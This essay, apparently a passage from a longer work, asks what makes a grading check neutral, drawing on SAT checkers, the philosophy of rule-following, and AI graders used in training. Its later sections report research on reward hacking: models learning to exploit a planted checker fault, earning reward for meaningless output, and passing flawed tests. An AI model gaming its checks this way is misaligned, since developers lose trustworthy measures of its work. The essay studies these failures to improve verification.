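If a program is still running after a million steps, an observer can report only that it hasn't stopped yet. Organizers often set a limit for this reason, but a limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on the computer. If a proof takes 60,000 seconds to check on the SAT Competition's machines, it fails under the 2025 limit of 45,000 seconds, but it would pass on a machine twice as fast. A limit on the number of steps avoids this, because every machine stops after the same step.

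As Wei points out, checking an answer to a competition maths problem is trivial with an answer key, and good test cases make code similarly easy to check. But graders who use a key depend on whoever worked it out, and they will all repeat its mistakes.

The last two features help people discover errors. A sceptic can write a new program to check SAT assignments in perhaps twenty lines, while writing a new physics simulator might take her years. When two graders disagree about a check made of exact steps, they can run it side by side and look for the first step where their results differ. Two examiners who disagree about an essay can't find such a step by rereading it.

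| Case | Rule complete in advance | Discrete input | Always ends | No limit decides | No stored answer | Short checker | Rerun settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying assignment (SAT) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proof that a formula has no solution | partly | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Jacobian counterexample, in fractions | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
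| Circle packing, in floating point | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Factors of RSA-260 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bitcoin hash puzzle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Checkmate | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess draw when time runs out | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Go score under Tromp–Taylor rules | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
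| Lean proof | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Score in a simulator | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Bug fix judged by hidden tests | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | yes | partly |
| Sum marked from an answer key | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Essay marked by traits | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Readers could reasonably disagree about the cells marked "partly", for which the table has no written rule.

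Counting the yeses would be a poor way to rank the cases, because the columns cover different kinds of features. A gap in the rule, an ambiguous input, an endless procedure or a limit that varies between machines can make competent graders disagree. A stored answer can instead make the verdict wrong. A short checker and a rerun don't make graders agree, but without them it would be hard to tell whether they did.

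### Neutral, or easy to train on?

Wei's five properties of verifiable tasks, from 2025, overlap with these features but answer a different question. Wei wanted to know which tasks people can train AI systems to do. His "verifier's law" is that a task is easier to train for the more verifiable it is, and he breaks verifiability down as follows:

| Property | What Wei means by it | What it mainly concerns |
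|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | everyone agrees what good solutions are | neutrality |
| Fast to verify | a few seconds per solution | ease of training |
| Scalable to verify | many solutions at once | ease of training |
| Low noise | the verdict follows the solution's quality closely | neutrality, in part |
| Continuous reward | solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | ease of training |

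Speed and scale matter in training because a system learns from a great many attempts, but they aren't necessary for neutrality. Wei's example of a slow check is testing a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but would take years to test. If the researchers fixed the measurements and the pass mark beforehand, the verdict could still be close to neutral.

A graded reward helps a learner that has not yet found a full solution, because closer attempts score higher. It doesn't help when every attempt scores the same. In the eight-clause formula discussed earlier, for example, every assignment satisfies exactly seven clauses, so a reward for each satisfied clause would not distinguish one assignment from another. Wei notes that trainers can also get a graded signal by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems.

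A check can be neutral without objective truth in Wei's sense. The scoring in the KataGo dispute was neutral, for example, but people did not agree on what a good result was. Agreement between graders also doesn't guarantee low noise. Graders could agree on an essay's score by counting its commas, but that score wouldn't closely follow the essay's quality. Low noise does require agreement, because if two graders give the same answer different verdicts, at least one of them isn't following its quality exactly.

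### Measuring disagreement

Under the definition of neutrality, a single disagreement between competent graders is enough to show that a check isn't neutral. People who rely on a check will usually want to know how often it happens. One way to find out is to have two people write checkers A and B from the same specification, without consulting each other, and run both on the same submissions. Their disagreement rate is

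d = the probability that A(x) ≠ B(x),

where x is a submission drawn at random from some source. If they disagree on 12 of 10,000 submissions, the estimate is 0.12 per cent.

How often two proof checkers agree depends on the source of the proofs as much as on the checkers. Lean's official kernel and nano-lean disagree on 37 per cent of the Arena tests that have no expected answer, but both accept all of Lean's mathematical library.

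Knight and Leveson ran a larger experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each test required 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. In a million random tests, six of the students' programs had no failures, and the worst had 9,656, or just under 1 per cent.

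Knight and Leveson tried hard to remove causes of disagreement other than programming errors. They corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed. In that experiment, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order had also produced slightly different numbers and so appeared to fail, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision. This precaution failed for four students, who compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact numbers, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by less than two millionths, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal.

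### What does a clean record prove?

The six programs without a failure might still fail occasionally. Suppose that a program disagrees with the reference program at a true rate p, and that the tests are independent random draws. The chance of n tests without a disagreement is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the upper limit with 95 per cent confidence. For a million tests, this limit is three in a million.

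In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients. At n = 30 it gives 10 per cent, while the exact figure is 9.5 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against combining several such limits, because their pessimism accumulates. If each of three stages of a check has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, adding their limits gives 0.9 per cent. But even if the three true failure rates added up to only 0.3 per cent, the chance of all three stages passing every test would be about 5 per cent.

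Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Before the main experiment, every student's program had to pass 200 random tests, which puts the upper limit on its likely failure rate at 1.5 per cent. The worst program failed 0.97 per cent of the time, and a program with that failure rate would pass 200 such tests about one time in seven.

The formula also assumes that nobody chooses submissions with the checker's faults in mind. A million ordinary proofs might never have triggered the Lean bug of July 2026, but one proof written to exploit it did. With circle packings, random submissions might seldom have overlaps between 10^−7 and 10^−6, so two checkers with those tolerances would nearly always agree. But a search program that maximizes its score under the 10^−6 tolerance will push overlaps into that range, and the checkers could then disagree about most of its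 best results.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A low disagreement rate can also come from shared mistakes. Let a and b be the rates at which two checkers give wrong verdicts, and c the rate at which both are wrong about the same submission. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when both checkers are wrong, they agree. The disagreement rate is therefore

d = a + b − 2c.

Suppose two checks are each wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01 per cent of cases and they disagree in 1.98 per cent, so comparing them will quickly reveal a problem. If they make the same errors, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases and they never disagree.

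Knight and Leveson found that more than one program failed in 1,255 of the million tests. Given the programs' individual failure rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed together. In one shared mistake, students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0° if that point is at the end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle, but they forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

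The study was about N-version programming, in which a system runs several independently written programs and follows the majority. Some supporters of the technique criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claims only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem. That result still makes it unsafe to assume independence elsewhere without evidence, which is hard to get. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Confirming that two checkers are both wrong no more than once in a trillion submissions would take about 3 trillion tests without a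 joint error.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in N-version programming now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The extra versions may add little reliability if one model writes them all and misreads the specification the same way each time.

Rerunning a faulty program is a weak check on its output because the program repeats its mistake. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a similar weakness in checking one memory against another, which he compares to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. If the reporter made a mistake, every copy contains it.

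### Does every rule need another rule?

All these comparisons depend on the assumption that a specification sets a definite requirement for each submission. Several philosophers have argued that no rule can determine how it should be applied. If they are right, even a complete specification cannot make a check neutral by itself.

Immanuel Kant gives a short version of the argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To apply a rule, a person has to recognize that a case falls under it. A second rule might tell her how to recognize such cases, but she would then have to apply that rule too. Kant concludes that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it from instructions. A doctor, a judge or a ruler may therefore know many excellent rules and still misapply them. He makes an exception for mathematics, because it can specify in advance both its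 rules and the cases they apply to.

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a similar regress in a mathematical proof. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept that two sides of a triangle are equal. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that both sides are equal to the same thing, but asks why it must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if both statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, then asks why it must accept the conclusion given all three, so Achilles needs a fourth premise. Months later they have written down more than a thousand premises and still need more.

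A Lean kernel that could only store premises would get stuck in the same way. To check g(f(a)), the kernel needs code that applies f to a, and that code is not another line in the proof. At some point, a checker has to carry out a step without a further instruction for how to do it.

In Wittgenstein's version, a pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and makes no mistakes up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. His teacher can protest that she meant him to write 1,002, but she hadn't thought about that step when she gave the instruction. Whatever the pupil writes, someone with enough ingenuity can find one reading of the instruction that fits it and another that conflicts with it.

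Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper puzzle in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she ought to answer 5. Without doubting her memory or arithmetic, the sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, since all her past answers fit both operations.

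He could ask the same about a SAT checker. Perhaps "satisfies every clause" has always meant "satisfies every clause, unless there are more than a trillion, in which case anything passes", and nothing any grader has ever done rules this out.

### Agreement in practice

Wittgenstein thinks the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding. The puzzle assumes that people have to interpret a rule before they can follow it, and any interpretation would then need interpreting too. Someone who has learned to use signposts goes the way they point without interpreting them, and she can do this because people use signposts in a regular way. Following a rule is in this sense a practice, which people learn through training and correction. He adds that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether somebody has obeyed a rule.

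Kripke reads Wittgenstein as conceding more to the sceptic, namely that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition. Other people may still say that she does, as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in simple cases, and her mistakes aren't bizarre.

Either way, correctness now depends largely on agreement, which seems to be a problem for the definition of neutrality, because that definition separates graders who agree because of a rule from graders who merely share a leaning. If what trained people agree on determines whether a rule has been followed correctly, it becomes harder to say how the 22 AI models that marked the Thai answers generously differ from 22 clerks checking a SAT assignment.

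When the Thai examiners disagreed, nothing in the regulation required either the strict one or the generous ones to back down. But if one of the clerks gets a different verdict, the others can show him the line where he misread a literal, and he will accept the correction.

Relying on agreement also doesn't require treating the majority as always right. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem even though it was wrong by their own standards. Wittgenstein denies that human agreement decides what is true, and describes the agreement he means as "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". People have to share ways of counting and measuring before they can disagree about a result. Similarly, they need a shared scoring rule before they can tell that a final ruling by Hart's scorer was mistaken.

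### Dispositions, and machines that break down

Other philosophers look for the missing fact in a speaker's dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked. On this view, the woman means plus because she would answer 125. But some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so her dispositions don't distinguish plus from a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is correct. A third objection is that meaning plus concerns what she ought to answer, not just what she would answer.

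Simon Blackburn answers the first objection by comparing a person to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although it will never get there. Perhaps a person can likewise be disposed to add numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could break there without becoming a different kind of thing, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe. Jared Warren deals with mistakes by counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. The Encyclopedia doubts that this helps, because a sceptic can say that a clear-headed person who means quus and answers 125 is making a mistake. A description of her condition cannot rule this out unless it mentions what she means.

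A sceptic about rule-following can still object when a computer does the checking. In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), Alan Berger explains Kripke's argument that people can say a machine has malfunctioned only if they already know which function it is supposed to compute. When Intel's Pentium chip gave wrong quotients, users called this a fault because they assumed the chip was meant to divide. A sceptic could say that it was correctly computing a different operation, which gives the same results as division for almost all inputs. The chip's physical makeup doesn't rule this out, so the only reply is to point to the purpose for which Intel made the chip and people bought it.

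### Does it help that the check is finite?

A formula with four variables has only sixteen complete assignments. Someone could list them all, mark each "accept" or "reject", and have every grader go through the whole list. The objection about numbers too large to read would then no longer apply, because every case would have come up. Listing every assignment isn't practical with 60 variables, but each step of the check is still simple. To evaluate a clause, a grader looks up values and applies "or", which has four cases when it joins two values, and each case will have come up many times in training.

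The sceptic can still point out that someone has to know how to read the list, and that the grader must repeat the steps for the next clause, when "do the same again" is the kind of rule that Wittgenstein's pupil misunderstood. But on any submission that people have checked, a deviant reading either made no difference to the verdict or changed it, in which case the graders can find the clause where it happened. The 3/n limit applies to unchecked submissions only if they resemble those already tested.

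The objection does expose a weakness in the definition of neutrality, which counts only graders who can follow each step without a mistake. If a grader reads "next clause" as the pupil read "add 2", the others will call him incompetent and exclude him. Someone could make a check look neutral by excluding every grader who disagrees. To prevent this, an organizer can test the graders' competence beforehand on separate tasks, such as reading numerals and copying symbols, and then count every disagreement among those who pass. The Thai examiners would presumably pass and still disagree about the three answers.

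The sceptic's argument applies equally to every rule, so it can't explain why graders disagree about an essay but agree about whether a clause is satisfied. It therefore doesn't show that SAT assignments are as open to judgment as essays. Wittgenstein himself distinguishes formulas that determine y for a given x, such as y = x², from those that don't, such as y ≠ x². When x is 3, people trained in algebra all get 9 from the first, but the second lets them choose any number except 9, and more training won't make them choose the same one. A specification with a gap is like the second formula, and its writers can fix the gap without solving Kripke's puzzle.

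### Thin rules and thick ones

In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston traces how people came to expect rules to work without judgment. She distinguishes thick rules from thin ones. According to one review, thick rules come with examples, observations and exceptions, and rules have grown thinner over the centuries until they approach algorithms. The Sydney Review of Books adds that until relatively recently "rule" could also mean a model or paradigm. A person who learned from a model had to work out for herself what to imitate.

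Every case in the table with a yes in every column is a thin rule. People can apply it without knowing about exceptions, as long as nothing unforeseen happens. When a chess clock breaks, the arbiter falls back on a thicker rule, one that calls for judgment, as Bitcoin's developers did when a total overflowed.

Daston goes further in a summary of her book, saying that people follow models, not rules. That is too strong for a clerk multiplying two factors of RSA-260, who doesn't need a model multiplication in front of him, but it is closer to the truth about how he learned to multiply. Kant called examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the frame that helped small children learn to walk, and people who write thin rules still supply examples. Knight and Leveson gave each student fifteen sets of radar data with the correct results, and answered questions about the specification by email. If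 a question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. The SAT Competition prints its four-variable formula and a complete proof next to the definition of the format, so a programmer can test her reading of the definition by running her checker on the example.

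## What happens when an AI is told to do the checking?

A teacher who wants an AI system to check answers can tell it to run a checker she already has, to judge each answer itself, or to write a checker for a goal she describes. Suppose pupils are asked to work out 125 × 80, which is 10,000. Her own checker accepts only the digits 10000. The AI system might write a checker that converts each answer to a number and accepts anything within one part in 10,000 of the product, to allow for rounding.

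| Pupil's answer | Run my checker | Judge the answer | Checker the AI might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | accept | accept | accept |
| 10^4 | reject | depends on whether the system thinks the pupil has finished the sum | accept |
| 10001 | reject | reject | accept |
| 10000, after two mistakes that cancel out | accept | depends on whether the system thinks the working matters | accept |

The pupil in the last row wrote that 125 × 8 is 100, then multiplied by 100 instead of 10.

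If the system runs the teacher's checker, its opinions about exponents and working don't affect the result. But it has to run the program rather than guess its output. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so models should do better on a sum, but a program that compares five digits gives the same result every time.

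If the system judges the answers, it has to fill any gaps in its instructions. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a model fairly detailed instructions for checking mathematical solutions. The model must reject a solution if it finds a specific error that changes the answer, and accept one with a correct answer and correct computations even if the proof is incomplete. If a suspected problem is ambiguous, it must accept, a rule chosen to avoid false rejects by allowing more false accepts. Even these instructions don't clearly settle the case of the pupil whose two wrong computations together left the answer unchanged.

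If the system writes the checker, it makes these decisions once, for every pupil. Anyone who runs the program will get the same verdicts, so the check is neutral, but it passes the wrong answer 10,001 because of a tolerance that the system chose. A teacher who tests it only on small products won't notice. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found the same tolerance in one of four checkers for mathematical answers. Given wrong answers that were off by one, this checker rejected all 1,081 where the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more.

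### Matching programs and model graders

AI developers need to check millions of mathematical answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers the developers have stored, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that a checker accepts. The checker is usually a matching program, which compares the model's final answer with the stored one using hand-written rules about which forms of an answer are equivalent.

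*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*) measured how well programs check answers by matching them to stored ones. The study took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, collected answers from several models, and used the language model GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the stored one. These labels served as the reference verdicts, and they agreed closely with those of people who labelled 1,000 examples. On one strong model's answers, more than 99 per cent of those accepted by three matching programs were right, but the programs also rejected 14 per cent of the right answers on average, and 22 per cent on the hardest set. Such a program may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, or 90° and 0.5π. Stronger models had more of their right answers rejected, partly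 because they solved harder problems whose answers the programs handled badly.

A language model can read answers more flexibly than a matching program can. Huang and colleagues gave several models the answers that a matching program had rejected. One with 7 billion parameters identified 59 per cent of the correct ones, but 21 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Matching programs also give different results for the same answer. Xin rewrote stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a mistake. The four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, yet their results differed on 49.9 per cent of the pairs. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures.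 These figures show that a published score depends on settings that few people report. They don't show how far a model's score would move, because real models add stray full stops less often than Xin did.

Xin left out answer forms that a checker was never claimed to handle, such as an answer inside a box. Someone has to decide which forms those are for each checker. Xin calls these decisions a judgment and published them so that others could contest them.

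Telling a model to accept "equivalent" answers can also leave it unclear which answers count. The grading instructions in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) require mathematical equivalence and give 5.656854249492381 as an acceptable answer when the stored one is 4√2. The decimal expansion of 4√2 never ends, so the two are not exactly equal, and a grader that applied the general rule strictly would reject the decimal even though the example allows it.

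Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. The rates they report vary a good deal:

| Grader | Tested on | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths answers | right answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |
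| Weak language model | criteria for medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak language model | criteria for science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Model graders usually accept too many wrong answers and matching programs usually reject too many correct ones, but the table has exceptions. On MATH-500, the language model made both errors more often than the matching program, and AceMath-7B-RM was far stricter than the matching program. Some model graders can also be led to pass empty or meaningless responses. Using a panel of model graders helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

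A strong model grader becomes highly important when answers are difficult to verify, according to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). The paper compared a matching program with 13 model graders on 168 answers that are hard to match, and also trained models with each kind of grader.

### What wrong verdicts do in training

Suppose an accepted answer earns the model 1 point and a rejected one earns 0. Let a be the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. A wrong answer then earns a points on average and a right one earns 1 − r, so the advantage of being right is

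J = 1 − a − r.

On MATH-500, J is 0.896 for the matching program and 0.502 for the language model. At J = 0, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so a model can't learn from the reward which answers are right.

Training can still work when many of the verdicts are wrong, if the errors are random. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent when trained with correct verdicts. A model from another family collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

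A checker's errors do more damage when a model can learn to cause them. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, researchers planted a fault that made the checker accept any response containing a particular word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. A fault that worked only half the time did not have this effect, because exploiting it earned too little reward.

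Huang and colleagues saw a natural version of this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a matching program alone, and its average on six maths tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0 per cent. When a general-purpose language model also reviewed the answers that the program rejected, the average reached 57.3 per cent, but training took about a quarter longer. They then trained a grader for the job. It was more accurate on stored examples, but after about 450 rounds the model it was grading began to earn rewards for meaningless output. The rewards rose steeply while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model's best average before this happened was 55.6 per cent.

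A grader that gave only a verdict, without first writing out its reasoning, remained reliable throughout the training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to mislead the grader. They recommend using matching programs where these rarely reject correct answers, and adding a model grader as a second check elsewhere.

### Whose judgment is in the answer key?

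Both kinds of grader rely on an answer key, which records somebody's earlier judgment. Competition problems are hard to grade any other way. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the key, checking a short final answer is almost as hard as solving the problem.

Gupta and Joshi collect several counts of errors in such stored judgments. Errors affected 11 per cent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of questions that ask for a database query, 62 per cent had annotation errors. The researchers who made that last count also gathered answers that a checker had marked wrong, to train on bad labels, and found that 16.4 per cent were correct.

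*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". One question, quoted in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. According to Apollodorus, he was Hermes. But Apollonius of Rhodes gives Jason a different mother, whose grandfather was Deion, so anyone writing an answer key with only one name has to choose which ancient writer to follow.

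The way the organizers chose questions may have concentrated the errors. According to Live Science, they tried each submission on AI models and automatically dropped it if the models got it right. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question survives. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions survived. If 2 per cent of 70,000 answer keys had been wrong, and all those questions had survived, they would have made up 1,400 of the 13,000, or nearly 11 per cent. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions, which should have removed some of the errors but required more judgment.

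The organizers also paid the public to find mistakes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* reports that they removed every error that people had correctly flagged by 21 March 2025, took out questions that were easy to look up, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April. That summer the research lab FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29 per cent had answers that conflicted with published research. The organizers reviewed the same questions and estimated that about 18 per cent had problems.

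One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, which lasted about a millisecond, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. An auditor could count it as a noble gas because of its column in the periodic table or exclude it because of its behaviour, so two careful auditors could disagree about the key as well as about the answer.

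The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with 1,000 questions. Errors in the answer key mattered little in January 2025, when the best model scored 8.3 per cent. They matter more as scores rise, because a model that answers every question correctly loses a point wherever the key is wrong.

Some developers use no human-written answer key and treat a model's most common answer as correct. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, that answer was wrong for about 26 per cent of the MATH-500 questions and 73 per cent of those from AIME 2024, a harder competition. Training can still work for a while, because a wrong attempt seldom matches a wrong key and so is still correctly marked wrong. In one case, only 37 per cent of the keys were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the verdicts were. But in another, longer training run,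 the share of correct verdicts fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising, because the key came from the model's own answers and the model had become more confident in its wrong ones.

### Unit tests

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, which run it on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Anyone who runs the same tests on the same code should normally get the same result, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. If the only test of a multiplication program is that 2 and 2 give 4, a program that adds the numbers will pass. Testing 125 and 80 as well would catch that mistake, but it wouldn't catch a program that handles negative numbers wrongly.

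Researchers can measure how often tests accept wrong programs by writing more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that a longer set of tests rejected. But when the researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, and the longer set had rejected the rest by mistake.

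SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI retired over flawed tests, also has false accepts. On 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. With one attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to have an AI system write the missing tests, which is the third of the teacher's options. When language models wrote tests to fill these gaps, 61.9 per cent of the time the tests were so strict that they rejected the reference patch. Checking each new test against a known good solution, which is another stored judgment, catches this error. In a small trial, a loop that ran the tests in an isolated environment repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60.

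Incomplete tests don't always harm training. Weak tests on MBPP raised a model's training score by 8.37 points without changing its accuracy on held-out tasks, and false accepts didn't increase over 800 steps. Replacing the tests with a model grader can be worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write programs using only a language model's verdicts, then ran the real tests on those programs. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. A grader could pass most of the correct programs and still train the model poorly.

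### Does a rule remove judgment or move it?

People draw opposite conclusions from this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the optimistic view that a deterministic checker removes the errors of a learned grader, so the only remaining failure is an answer that passes without being correct. Someone who holds this view can point to RSA-260, where the delegate only applies a standard chosen by the person who set the task. If the product matched, even a delegate who badly wanted the factorization to fail would have to report the match or tell a lie that anyone could expose.

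A critic can reply that people had already made the judgments before the delegate started work. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes how its team examined several matching programs by hand on a small set of problems, ruled out two, and compared the rest using both human judgments and the programs' results. Gupta and Joshi add that even the intended verdict is the designer's choice. A designer who cares about valid reasoning should treat a correct answer from faulty steps as a false accept, and so fail the pupil with the two mistakes, while a designer who cares only about answers should pass her.

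More accurate graders don't solve this problem. In one study of medical answers, a strong model grader applied a list of criteria without the growing errors that a weak one made. Yet on 78.4 per cent of the questions, judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the model as it had been before training. The list had left out much of what made an answer good.

The critic is right that the judgment moves into the rule, but wrong to suggest that moving it achieves little. A teacher who writes "accept 10000 and nothing else" has made one decision, which parents can read and dispute before anyone sits the test. If a model judges 10,000 scripts instead, it makes a separate decision on each, and the teacher can discover its biases only by rereading many of them. The written rule therefore gives people more control over the grading, even if it reflects the teacher's values.

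The optimist's argument, however, applies only when the AI runs a checker that someone else wrote. An AI that writes the checker builds its own standards into the rule, where they are harder to notice because every later verdict is consistent. The argument also relies on tasks that people picked because they could state the rule. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives translation as a task where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, and calls it circular to use one model to check another's translation. Success with factoring and arithmetic shows that people can delegate the checking once they have written down what they want, which they have not managed to do for many tasks. It is therefore weak evidence about translation or medical advice.

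### Is a solved problem the goal?

Even a perfect rule can measure the wrong thing, and mathematicians now disagree about whether this has happened in their field. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding.

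They argue that a person's solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Students also learned by working on problems, whether or not they solved them. A company that rushes out a stream of results can deliver solutions without the ideas, discussion or learning. A proof checker would return the same verdict on a proof in either case, so its verdicts are as reliable as before, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has learned anything.

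Tao went further in a lecture at Caltech that October. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* quotes him as saying that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms the long-term health of mathematics. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding has practical value because people who lack it can't work out which questions they need answered. Mathematicians therefore can't simply answer the questions other people bring them.

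Some researchers reject the declaration's reasoning. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and he thinks they can build on formally checked machine proofs in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but finds the complaint awkward coming from a profession that hires by counting papers, since universities and journals judged work by output long before AI companies did.

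Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disputes that all mathematicians have the same primary goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and use problems to get it. Gowers thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and worries that the declaration could imply to many mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, a company that rewards its models for each accepted proof takes a side in a disagreement among mathematicians, however reliable its proof checker is.
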